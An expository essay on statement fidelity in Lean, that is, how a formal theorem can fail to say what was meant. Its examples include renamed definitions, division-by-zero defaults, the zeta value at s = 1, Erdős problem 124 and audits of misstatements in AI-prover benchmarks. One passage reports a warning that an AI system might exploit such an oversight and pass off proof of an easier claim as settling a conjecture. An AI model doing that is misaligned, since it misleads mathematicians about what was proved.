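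Even without an open definition, the person who writes the challenge can get it wrong. If the challenge imports the file that redefines `+`, "2 + 3 = 6" in the challenge also means multiplication, so the two statements match and every kernel accepts the proof. For readers who doubt that a theorem means what it appears to mean, the manual recommends checking the statement and all the definitions it refers to, especially custom notation and type classes, which Lean uses to look up what a symbol such as `+` means for a given type. Some external checkers can help by printing the kernel's expression directly, without the source file's notation.

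For this reason, Lean's AI formalization leaderboard handles statements and proofs differently. Comparator checks solutions automatically, but new problems must go through a careful review before they join the benchmark. According to the manual, even the strictest check still assumes, among other things, that the challenge file contains no human error. Additional kernels and a stronger sandbox can't catch such an error, because comparator uses the challenge file as its standard for what the theorem should say.

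## Statement fidelity: what it is for a formal statement to say what was meant

Comparator cannot catch the human error of writing a challenge file that doesn't express the intended claim. A formal statement is faithful, or has statement fidelity, if it has the same meaning as the informal claim; otherwise it is a misstatement. The formal statement includes every definition it uses, so a line that looks correct is still a misstatement if it relies on a wrong definition of "prime" elsewhere in the library.

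Fidelity is a relation between a formal statement and the claim it is meant to express, and only the formal statement is in the file. The same statement can be faithful to one claim but not to another. "Every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded" faithfully states the boundedness theorem but misstates the extreme value theorem, which adds that the function reaches its largest and smallest values. Fidelity is also separate from truth. A faithful statement of a false conjecture is false, while a misstatement may well be true and have a valid proof.

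### The renaming argument

No kernel can establish fidelity, even one that works perfectly. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The kernel's verdict depends only on the expressions it receives and the rules it applies to them.
2. Those rules use names only as labels. If somebody replaces every name throughout a file, always giving different things different names, the verdict stays the same.
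3. What a reader takes a statement to say does depend on the names.

So two files can get the same verdict even though readers take their theorems to say different things.

The second premise needs a small qualification for Lean. The kernel has arithmetic shortcuts for particular operations on `Nat`, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers*, so a renaming would also have to cover the names that trigger them. Otherwise the kernel would fall back on the slow definitions and might run out of memory. But the shortcuts must agree with the definitions for the system to be sound, so they do not affect which statements are provable.

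A joke library from a programmer shows what renaming can do. tyilo (2025), in *Nat2*, made the natural numbers start from 2, to annoy both those who start from 0 and those who start from 1. The type has the same structure as `Nat`, with a different name for the first constructor. If addition follows the same recursion as before, so does the proof of `zero_add`:

```lean
inductive Nat2 where
  | two : Nat2
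  | succ : Nat2 → Nat2

def add (m : Nat2) : Nat2 → Nat2
  | .two => m
  | .succ n => .succ (add m n)

theorem two_add (n : Nat2) : add .two n = n := by
  induction n with
  | two => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat2.succ ih
```

The kernel accepts this for the same reasons it accepted `zero_add`. A reader who relies on the names will read the theorem as 2 + n = n.

The idea is much older than proof assistants. David Hilbert is said to have remarked that one should be able to replace "points, lines and planes" in geometry with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". He meant that a geometric proof should rely only on the axioms, not on what the words bring to mind, and a kernel checks every proof in this way.

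A verdict can still be evidence against a reading. Anyone who reads `two_add` as 2 + n = n knows that this is false, so when the system accepts it, they have reason to suspect either the system or their reading. But as with the Collatz "disproof", they will notice the problem only if they already have a view of the answer.

### What definitions settle

One objection is that a statement's meaning comes from its definitions, not its names. The first line of `add` shows that the constructor `two` behaves like zero, and renaming it would not change that. On this view, the kernel checked a definite statement, which the reader of `two_add` read carelessly.

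The objection is right that definitions preserve a great deal, but they do so only down to the primitives. `add` is defined by recursion on an inductive type, and the reader has to know already what an inductive type is and what "for every" means, because no definition in the file explains either. In practice this causes little trouble, because people who learn Lean's type theory rarely disagree about its basic notions.

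The more serious limit is that definitions inform only the people who read them. The kernel unfolds a definition whenever a proof requires it, but that does nothing for a person who has read only the theorem. Suppose that somebody swaps the names `Even` and `Odd` everywhere in a library. This definition and theorem would then be part of it:

```lean
def Odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem odd_add (a b : Nat) : Odd a → Odd b → Odd (a + b) :=
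  fun ⟨j, hj⟩ ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by omega⟩
```

The kernel has checked that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem appears to state that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, which is false because 1 + 3 = 4. Every other theorem in the library still passes because the swap was consistent. As with the redefined `+`, comparator will not detect the problem if the challenge file imports the library.

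Hilary Putnam gave a more radical argument of this kind in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value although "cat" now refers to cherries. He concluded that the truth values of whole sentences do not settle what their words refer to. The reinterpretation can extend to every word, including those used in definitions, so looking up a definition does not rule it out. The swapped library is a milder problem, because reading the definition of `Odd` exposes it.

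### Where the natural numbers begin

Readers can also interpret the same untampered file differently because their conventions differ. Suppose its theorem is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. This is false for mathematicians who start the natural numbers at 0, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, but true for those who start at 1, who will read it as the case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Euler proved.

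If the logic is consistent and the kernel correctly accepts the proof, the file's definitions must make the first number behave like 1. For example, adding the first number to m might give the successor of m, whereas in Lean it gives m itself. Both communities have the same file and the same verdict, but only the second understands the theorem correctly without opening the definitions. The first thinks the correct file contains a blatant falsehood, and can discover the misunderstanding only by reading how the file defines addition.

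The communities are invented, but both conventions are in use. Lean's natural numbers start at 0. In the library of Metamath, another proof system, ℕ excludes 0 and ℕ₀ includes it. Metamath Proof Explorer's *flt0* (2024) states that if Fermat's equation A^N + B^N = C^N holds for complex numbers A, B and C and an exponent N in ℕ₀, then N is in ℕ. To a Metamath user, this means that N is not 0. The proof is that if N were 0, every power would be 1, and 1 + 1 is not 1. A Lean user who assumes that ℕ includes 0 will think the theorem is empty, since its conclusion repeats the assumption about N. The theorem also depends on the convention that 0⁰ is 1. If 0⁰ were 0, then A = 0 and B = C = 1 would be a solution with N = 0.

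Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem avoids the difficulty. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, a plan for a Lean proof that sets informal statements beside formal ones, gives the informal claim for exponent 3 as "There are no solutions in positive integers". Written out, the Lean version amounts to this:

```lean
∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3
```

The three conditions exclude the trivial solutions if the natural numbers start at 0, and are redundant if they start at 1. The claim is the same either way, so readers don't need to know which convention the author followed.

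Another solution is to use a type that has no zero. *Proof Assistant Projects*, a collection of Lean code, includes a lemma that derives Fermat's Last Theorem over the positive natural numbers, `ℕ+`, from Mathlib's version. The `ℕ+` statement needs no conditions on a, b and c, because the type excludes zero. It is shorter, but a reader who overlooks the plus sign will misread it.

The type of the variables matters even when zero causes no trouble. Mathlib defines Fermat's claim for a general number system and a chosen exponent. According to its documentation, the claim is false for exponent 3 over the real numbers, where a = b = 1 and c = ∛2 is a solution. Only the type of a, b and c differs from the claim for the natural numbers.

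### When the convention changes later

A statement's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same, because readers come to define its terms differently. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested to Euler that every whole number greater than 2 is a sum of three primes. Goldbach counted 1 as a prime, so 3 qualified as 1 + 1 + 1. Mathematicians no longer count 1 as a prime, so the same sentence is now false, because the smallest sum of three primes is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

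Suppose Goldbach had published his conjecture as a Lean file in 1742, using his own definition of a prime, which differs from the modern one. The file would pass the same checks today, and it would still be faithful to the claim he intended. But a modern reader who saw only the theorem statement would misunderstand it, because people now associate a different claim with the same words, and nothing in the file records that change. An author can guard against this by publishing the definitions with the theorem, but that helps only readers who look at them.

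Libraries also change their conventions. In *opentheory-users Digest, Vol 38, Issue 3*, Leslie-Hurd (2015) replied to a user who had noticed that a library for the HOL family of provers had changed its definition of real division, so that the equation defining x / y now required y to be nonzero. The expression "x / 0" looks the same after such a change, but theorems about its value may no longer be provable. Rechecking the library will expose any proof that relied on the old value, but it will not alert a reader who remembers the old definition that the meaning of a surviving theorem has changed.

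### Values where mathematics leaves a gap

A default-value convention is a library's choice of a value for an expression that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. The most familiar case is division by zero. In Lean, 5 / 0 = 0, and the remainder of 5 on division by 0 is 5. Another case is Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers, which gives 2 − 3 = 0 and made the axiom `sub_add_back` false.

Systems can differ in these choices. 5 mod 0 is 5 in Lean and, according to its tutorial, in Isabelle, but it was 0 in Coq at the time of the Rocq forum thread *Division and Mod by 0*. The equation "5 mod 0 = 5" was therefore a theorem in two of these systems and refutable in the third. None of the three was mistaken, because ordinary arithmetic gives the expression no value.

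People who meet 1/0 = 0 for the first time often suspect a contradiction. Wayne (2018), in *1/0 = 0*, goes through the usual attempt to derive one:

1. 1/0 = 0, by the convention.
2. Multiplying both sides by 0 gives (1/0) · 0 = 0.
3. Rearranging the left side gives 1 · (0/0) = 0.
4. Since 0/0 = 1, it follows that 1 = 0.

The first three steps are valid under the convention. The fourth relies on the rule a/a = 1, which holds only if a is not 0. Giving 1/0 a value does not give 0 an inverse, so the rule still needs that condition, and Lean will reject the proof at that step. In Lean, the conditions that people normally attach to a division are attached to the theorems about division.

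A total function, one with a value for every input, also makes some theorems simpler. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, observes that (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z now holds for all z, so it can be used without first proving that z is not 0. He adds that the definition is conservative, in that theorems that do not mention division are unaffected and those that do can be read with the special case in mind. At worst, he writes, it is a well-defined operation that differs from ordinary division.

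The alternatives also have drawbacks. In a type theory, division can take a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not 0. To write 1/(2/3 + 4/5), an author would then have to prove that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are all nonzero. A free logic lets an author state and prove that an expression is defined, but x = x may fail when x is undefined. In a reply to Manfred Kerber on the Isabelle mailing list, Paulson wrote that such systems "never catch on because they are tiresome to use", since they generally force users to show that every part of an expression is defined.

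Default values do not lead to invalid proofs, but the complaint that they mislead readers is harder to answer. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, told the Lean community that when he sees "a / b = 0" he concludes that a is 0 and does not think of the case b = 0. Jireh Loreaux, defending Mathlib's practice, agreed that readers could misinterpret such statements but considered the convention worth it. Bhavik Mehta added that a statement can look reasonable and fail to mean what it should, although Lean will still accept only correct proofs of it.

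Boldt's best example was the rule for changing variables in an integral, which equates the integral of a function g over one region with an integral over another. Mathlib's version does not require g to be integrable, because Mathlib gives an integral that does not exist the value 0. Boldt worried that one side might be 0 because its integral did not exist, while the other side's integral existed and equalled 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that the preceding theorem in the library rules this out by showing that one side is integrable exactly when the other is. So a reader can recover the ordinary meaning, but needs both the definitions and a second theorem that the first does not mention.

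Default values can also combine with an ambiguous word. In *A Formal Refutation of “Any Number Divided by Itself Is a Whole* (2026), an AI pipeline that translates English into Lean "refuted" the claim that any number divided by itself is a whole number. It took a whole number to be a positive one, because a/a should be 1, and then used Lean's 0/0 = 0 as the counterexample. The result depends on both choices:

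| Meaning of "whole number" | Treatment of 0/0 | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … | equal to 0 | false |
| 0, 1, 2, … | equal to 0 | true |
| either | undefined, so the claim leaves out a = 0 | true |

Most people who make this claim mean the last row, but Lean checked the first row. The paper is open about both choices and presents them as a lesson in implicit conventions, but its title announces a refutation of the English sentence.

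### The Riemann hypothesis at s = 1

In one case a default value nearly changed the meaning of a famous conjecture. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) has a value for every complex number s except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lean, however, also requires a value for ζ(1). Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that this value came from an earlier default and that nobody chose it.

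Mathlib builds the function in three steps. The first defines a function Λ₀ that has a value everywhere without any help from a convention. The second sets

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

and the third multiplies Λ(s) by a known factor to get ζ(s). At s = 1 the last term in the second step is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0. The known factor is 1 at that point, so Mathlib's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Loeffler first announced was that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed, in a discussion that followed a Twitter post, that it did not exclude s = 1. The formal definition gives ζ(1) a value that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been trivially false.

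A long calculation showed that Mathlib's value for ζ(1) is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. This is about −0.98, so s = 1 was not a counterexample to the formal statement. Mathlib now includes a proof that ζ(1) is not 0, and Buzzard reported in the discussion with Boldt that the formal hypothesis now has the condition s ≠ 1, although this condition is not strictly necessary.

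A different default might have revealed the problem sooner. Paulson describes a practice for cases with no convenient neutral value, in which the system provides some value but gives no way to determine it. The "natural number less than 0" is then an unknown number, equal to the "smallest even prime greater than 2", because nothing satisfies either description. If ζ(1) had been unknown in this sense, nobody could have proved that it was not 0, and anyone trying to prove Loeffler's first version would eventually have been stuck at s = 1.

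Another natural way to state the Riemann hypothesis would have produced a false statement. When s has real part above 1, ζ(s) is the sum of the series 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and Mathlib has a general function, `LSeries`, for sums of this kind. Loeffler and Stoll designed it to return 0 wherever the series does not converge absolutely. If an author used `LSeries` in place of the zeta function, every point with real part 1 or less would count as a zero, and points such as 0.7 would be counterexamples to the formal statement.

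Loeffler and Stoll warned that an AI system might exploit an oversight of this kind, leading mathematicians to believe it had settled a conjecture when it had settled a much easier one. Their concern is now practical. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in November 2026.

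### Junk theorems

Mathlib's formula for ζ(1) is a junk theorem, a theorem that holds because of how a library represents its objects and has no counterpart in ordinary mathematics. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects fourteen of them, all formally verified. In one, the third coordinate of a certain rational number is a bijection. In another, the Riemann hypothesis belongs to the topological closure of a certain set.

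The theorem about the rational number follows from how Lean represents rational numbers and negation. Lean stores a rational number as a numerator, a denominator and two proofs. The first proof, which is the third coordinate, shows that the denominator is not 0. In Lean, a proof that something is not the case is a function that turns any proof of it into a proof of `False`. Neither "the denominator is 0" nor `False` has any proofs, so this function goes from an empty type to an empty type and is trivially a bijection.

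According to the collection, the first ten theorems come from particular definitions in Mathlib. Avoiding one convention may only introduce another oddity. For example, if subtraction on the natural numbers is a partial function, "two minus three" equals an element of the extended natural numbers, a different number system. Other theorems in the list come from the type theory itself or from design decisions peculiar to Lean, and a better library could not remove them.

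Most junk theorems are harmless. A mathematician is unlikely to ask whether a coordinate of a rational number is a bijection, so the answer will not mislead anyone. But these theorems show that Lean can accept a sentence as well formed when it corresponds to no informal claim. The formula for ζ(1) is more worrying because a reasonable statement of a real conjecture can include ζ(1) by accident.

### What could count as saying the same thing

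Defining fidelity in terms of "what the informal claim says" leaves open how to check whether a statement is faithful. One possible criterion is provable equivalence. Given a formal statement of the claim that everybody already accepts as faithful, a new statement would also be faithful if Lean could prove the two equivalent.

This fails as soon as the statements have proofs, because any two proved statements are provably equivalent:

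```lean
theorem same (P Q : Prop) (p : P) (q : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun _ => q, fun _ => p⟩
```

If P and Q have both been proved, each implies the other, because the existing proof of Q still works when P is assumed, and vice versa. Given a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean can therefore prove that the theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The axiom `propext` then makes the two statements equal, yet nobody would accept 2 + 2 = 4 as a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

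A natural repair is to require a proof of equivalence that does not use the theorem. *Documentation Verification Report* lists a Mathlib result of this kind that relates Fermat's claim over the natural numbers, the integers and the rationals. Multiplying a rational solution by a common denominator gives an integer solution. If the exponent is even, dropping the minus signs then gives a solution in positive numbers. If it is odd, moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation does the same. The argument never relies on there being no solutions, so it shows something about how the three claims are related.

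The same repair would be useful for the Riemann hypothesis. In 2020 Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich wrote a Lean statement of it that replaces ζ(s) with η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …, which equals (1 − 2^(1−s)) · ζ(s). The first factor has zeros on the line where the real part of s is 1, so a statement about η has to exclude them. Loeffler and Stoll wrote that proving this version equivalent to theirs would be interesting, but that they had not tried.

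The repaired criterion still has two weaknesses. "Without using the theorem" is hard to make precise, because a proof of equivalence might prove the theorem again along the way. Logicians can rule this out by working in a theory too weak to prove the theorem, but for something as simple as 0 + n = n, any theory with enough induction to be useful already proves it. The criterion also accepts too much. Lagarias's proof that his inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis does not assume the hypothesis, so the inequality would count as a faithful statement of it. But the two differ in meaning, and a person could understand the inequality without having heard of the zeta function.

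Equivalence also depends on the setting. Mathlib has a relaxed variant of Fermat's claim that permits certain trivial solutions. It is equivalent to the original over the natural numbers and the integers, but for polynomials the variant is true and the original is false. An author who checked that the two agree for whole numbers and then generalised could state the wrong theorem.

Under a stricter criterion, a formal statement is faithful if each notion in it is defined as it is in a textbook. This rules out 2 + 2 = 4 and Lagarias's inequality, but applied literally it also rules out good statements. A textbook may define ζ as the only holomorphic function (one with a complex derivative everywhere it is defined) that agrees with the series for real parts above 1, while Mathlib defines it in the three steps through Λ₀. Matching the two definitions requires a proof that Mathlib's function has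 the properties in the textbook definition. Those properties determine its value everywhere except at s = 1, where the unchosen value was.

In his 1967 paper on "informal rigour", the logician Georg Kreisel applied such reasoning to an informal notion. He considered whether the formal rules of first-order logic capture what people mean by a valid argument. He argued that everything the rules derive is valid in the informal sense, and that everything valid in that sense holds in every structure that set theory can describe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the rules derive whatever holds in all those structures. Derivability and truth in all those structures therefore coincide, and informal validity, which lies between them, must coincide with them too.

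The same kind of argument works for Loeffler's first statement. That version includes s = 1, so it implies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. The ordinary hypothesis implies the present Mathlib version, which excludes s = 1. The present version implies the first because Lean has a proof that ζ(1) is not 0. All three are therefore equivalent. Only the last implication is between two formal statements. For the other two, a person has to judge that Mathlib's function is the zeta function everywhere except at 1.

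Rudolf Carnap's account of explication suggests a different standard. An explication replaces an inexact concept with an exact one. Carnap judged the replacement by its similarity to the old concept and its usefulness, among other things, because an inexact concept has no exact meaning to match. Ordinary division has no value at 0, so 1/0 = 0 can be neither an accurate nor an inaccurate report of it. On this view, a faithful statement agrees with the informal claim wherever the claim applies, and its truth does not depend on the default values elsewhere. The present version of Loeffler's statement passes this test, but his first version fails because it would have become false if the default had made ζ(1) equal to 0. In a library, the stricter standard is worth the extra condition, because other people will copy a statement and adapt it to functions whose default values nobody has worked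 out.

All of these standards eventually depend on people who know the subject recognising the formal statement as the claim they had in mind. Their recognition is evidence of fidelity but does not define it, because experts can be wrong about it. Loeffler, an expert on zeta functions, overlooked the case s = 1. Other experts found the gap, which fits Pollack's advice to discuss a formal statement with other knowledgeable readers.

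Pollack also thought that the problem might shrink if, in the distant future, mathematicians worked formally from the start. They would state new conjectures using shared formal definitions, and nobody would need to ask whether a string of symbols is really Fermat's Last Theorem. Part of this has already happened. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparator matched the statement of its proof to Mathlib's own. Because this compares two formal statements, it supports the proof's fidelity only as far as people have good reason to trust Mathlib's version. They have good reason to trust it for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and is easy to read.

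## How formal statements go wrong in practice

Most formal statements are longer than Fermat's Last Theorem and have had fewer readers. They mostly appear in benchmarks for AI provers, collections of open problems, or the code accompanying a single paper. Reviewers keep finding misstatements in all three, including in statements that experts wrote by hand.

If a faulty formal statement is false, nobody can prove it, and an AI system may report a "counterexample" to a claim that mathematicians never made. If it is easier to prove than the intended claim, people can mistake its proof for a proof of that claim.

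### The usual mistakes

A translator may leave out a hypothesis. ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, includes one from Axler's linear algebra textbook about a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits the hypothesis that V is finite-dimensional. It is still true, and more general than the exercise, because the axiom of choice, which Lean has, guarantees such a subspace in every vector space. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) are therefore mistaken when they call the hypothesis essential in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five Lean benchmarks. The Lean version is nevertheless a misstatement, because proving it requires an argument about infinite-dimensional spaces that the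 exercise was meant to spare the student.

Omissions do more harm at the edge of a theorem's range. Mathematicians often don't explicitly exclude the smallest cases, since no reader would apply the theorem to them, but a formal statement covers every case that its hypotheses allow. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, found an example in a 2021 paper on thresholds. Its main theorem bounds a number between 0 and 1 above by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a positive whole number. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, so the theorem would require a positive number to be at most 0. The theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2, which the paper does not say. This omission would not mislead a specialist, but a literal Lean transcription of the theorem would be false.

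Default values can turn an edge case into a free proof. Problem 480 in the online collection of Paul Erdős's problems concerns an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. It asks whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

|x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n)

According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a formal version required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. If n is 0, the left side is xₘ minus itself, which is 0. The right side is 1/0, which Lean also evaluates as 0. So the inequality holds for every m when n is 0, which trivially gives the infinitely many pairs (m, n) that the statement requires.

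The same audit ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of the five benchmarks. They flagged 1,518 places where a statement divides without visibly ruling out a zero divisor, and 796 where subtracting natural numbers might give zero instead of a negative number. These are only warnings, because the surrounding text often makes the expression harmless. On one benchmark, a language model that read the context dismissed about a third of the warnings.

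Hypotheses can also contradict one another, so that the theorem is about nothing. In CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, an early version of one statement needed N to be the smallest period of a sequence W. It included this condition:

```lean
∀ N' < N, ¬ Periodic W N'
```

Here N' can be 0, and every sequence repeats itself after zero steps, so no positive N meets the condition. A prover could derive `False` from the hypotheses, and anything follows from `False`, so it could finish the proof without using any combinatorics.

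A local definition that differs from the standard one is harder to spot, because it may read like a textbook definition. A perfect set is a closed set with no isolated points. An exercise in Rudin's analysis textbook asks for a proof that, in a separable metric space, every closed set is the union of a perfect set and a countable one. Mathlib had no definition of "perfect" when ProofNet first came out, so ProofNet defined a perfect set as a closed set that equals the set of its cluster points. In Mathlib, the cluster points of a set include its isolated points, so every closed set qualifies as perfect, and the exercise can be solved trivially by taking the closed set itself and the empty set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues regard ProofNet's definition as interchangeable with the one Mathlib later adopted, but the two are equivalent only if isolated points do not count as cluster points.

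Some statements are wrong before anyone translates them. ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, has one about the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Writing u for y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, and the standard method gives solutions with

u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

The problem's English text swaps x and u. For example, when x = 1 and y = 4, u is 2, and the correct formula holds with n = 1. The text's version would make 1 + 2√3 a power of 2 + √3, which it is not. The Lean statement repeats this mistake and also omits the definition of u as y − 2x.

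### Solovay's axiom

Quantifiers cause trouble when they are in the wrong order or their scope is too wide. "Every number has a larger number" is true, but swapping the quantifiers gives "some number is larger than every number", which is false. Robert Solovay, one of the best-known set theorists of his generation, was caught out by a mistake about scope.

Solovay wrote a set of axioms for arithmetic in Metamath. One of them defines "less than": x < y exactly when some z satisfies y = x + z + 1. In ordinary logic, the z in that sentence is a private label, and anyone who substitutes an expression containing another z has to rename one of them first. Metamath, however, permits the clash unless the author adds a condition forbidding it, and Solovay's axiom lacked the condition. Mario Carneiro explained the result in Buzzard's thread *metamath natural number game* (2021) by writing both versions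 in Lean. In current notation they are roughly:

```lean
-- what Solovay meant
axiom lt_def (x y : ℕ) : x < y ↔ ∃ z, y = x + (z + 1)

-- what he wrote
axiom lt_def' (x y : ℕ → ℕ) (z : ℕ) :
  x z < y z ↔ ∃ z, y z = x z + (z + 1)
```

In the second version x and y may depend on z, and the quantifier on the right captures that z. If x is 0, y is z, and z = 1, the left side becomes 0 < 1, which is true. The right side becomes the statement that some number z equals z + 1, which is false. The axiom makes the two sides equivalent, so it yields a contradiction.

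The contradiction did no harm because, according to Carneiro, Solovay's file existed for theoretical analysis and contained no proofs. The mistake became more widely known through a number game that was built on the file and included a proof that 0 = 1. A tool already used on Metamath's main library would have caught the mistake, but it did not suit this file's unusual design.

Solovay was careful about such things. In the same thread, Jason Rute recalled hearing that Solovay had discovered one of the two inconsistencies in the kernel of HOL Light, though he could not find the story documented. Jeremy Avigad, who had told him the story, remembered that bug as another problem with renaming variables.

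### Erdős problem 124

When a source is ambiguous, no formal statement can match every reading of it. Browning and colleagues had this problem with research papers, which rely on unwritten conventions that experts in the field know. A "solution" of a differential equation may be a classical one or one of several kinds of weak solution, and a "Fourier transform" may be a function or a more general object called a distribution. When Browning and colleagues could not tell which was meant, they wrote to the papers' authors. Nobody could ask Erdős what he meant in problem 124, because he died in 1996.

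The problem starts with whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all different and all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

The problem is harder if 1 does not count as a power. In that version, the sums may use only the powers from some chosen exponent upwards, and the numbers must have no common factor greater than 1, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. In the easier version, each number also contributes its zeroth power, which is 1. Erdős stated the problem in three papers, two of which leave out the restriction that makes it hard.

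At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, on a formal statement of the problem. Within hours it had found a proof of the easier version and written it in Lean. The mathematics is short:

1. List all the powers in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.
2. Take any entry x. For each number d, the powers of d that come earlier in the list are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last one before some power dᵐ that is at least x.
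3. Those earlier powers add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
4. Adding this up over all the numbers d, and using the condition on them, shows that the entries before x total at least x − 1.
5. So no entry exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1. By a known result called Brown's criterion, the sums then leave no gaps. If the earlier entries can make every number up to S, adding an entry no larger than S + 1 extends this to every number up to S plus that entry.

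The argument covers every positive whole number, however small. It fails if 1 is not available, because the first entry for 3, 4 and 7 is then 3, so 1 and 2 cannot be made.

Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) brought Harmonic's result to the Lean community's chat server on 30 November. Before celebrating, Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was right, and he thought there might be an issue with it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he said it was the easier of two versions, and that the solution did not appear to address the harder one, which Erdős had published with Burr, Graham and Li in 1996. He considered the solved version about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that people had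 thought seriously about it, since he himself had only copied it onto the site and moved on.

Bloom also suggested that Erdős may have had the hard version in mind throughout, known the easy argument, and miswritten the question in two obscure problem collections of 1997. He called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it: the 1996 paper would probably have mentioned the easy argument if its four authors had known it. James Hanson thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the problem down wrongly.

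Ammanamanchi and colleagues count the case as a misformalization, a formal version weaker than Erdős intended, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The Lean statement was a faithful translation of a question Erdős published in 1997, and nobody knows whether that text matched his intention. The trouble came from the label "Erdős problem 124", which covered two questions. Anyone who heard that AI had solved a problem open for nearly 30 years could reasonably have assumed it was the hard one.

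In the same thread, Joseph Myers argued that problems do not divide neatly into solved and unsolved. Some are open only because few people have tried them, some have solutions in forgotten papers, and some are much easier as literally worded than as intended, so someone has to reformulate the question before it is worth asking.

### How often statements are wrong

The best-studied collection is miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems at the level of school olympiads. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports a detailed human audit of it. Browning and colleagues give two newer figures. The first comes from formal statements they wrote over ten months for the main theorems of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They reviewed each statement by hand, then had AI models audit the results and reviewed the models' findings themselves. The second is the number of repairs made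 to Formal Conjectures, a collection, mainly of open problems, run by Google DeepMind.

| Collection | Formal statements | Who found the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | Human auditors, 2025 | About 40% contained an error |
| *Annals* theorems | 50 | AI models after human review, 2026 | 11 misstated (22%) |
| Formal Conjectures | 3,604 | The project's contributors | 511 fixes merged by 2 October 2026 |

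These rows measure different things. The miniF2F figure describes the benchmark before the auditors released a corrected edition, miniF2F-v2, so it doesn't apply to the version people should use now. Most problems in the original were also simplified, which made them easier than intended. The corrected edition has far fewer known faults, but the checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran still certified eight in each of its two variants, including three statements with counterexamples.

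Formal Conjectures has had 511 fixes across 3,604 statements, or about one for every seven. The share of statements with errors could be higher or lower, since one statement may need several fixes and nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

The *Annals* figure is the most informative, because the people who wrote the statements included experienced Lean users and mathematicians from a range of fields, and they had missed the 11 mistakes when reviewing their own work. They corrected all 11 before release and know of no others. The sample favours easy statements. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and formalized 36 of the 40 in the easiest class but only three of the 130 in the three hardest. Statements that need many new definitions offer more opportunities for mistakes, so the share of misstatements would probably be higher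 among the harder papers.

The audit also found that in seven of the 50 published papers, the main theorem was false as printed because the paper omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one such as the ℓ ≥ 2 above. Human readers supply these assumptions without noticing. A translator who copies theorems word for word will therefore sometimes produce a false statement, and one who silently adds the missing assumptions has to guess what the author meant.

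Automatic checkers find only a small part of what careful readers find. Across all 13 benchmark versions, Ammanamanchi and colleagues obtained 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Half of those 398 concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The totals count the same problem more than once if it appears in several versions, so dividing them by the number of problems would not give an error rate. In an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, the checkers certified 13 faults, under 3% of its problems, compared with the 40% that human auditors reported for the benchmark. A machine can certify that a statement is false or that its hypotheses conflict, but it cannot certify in this way that a true and sensible statement belongs to a different problem.

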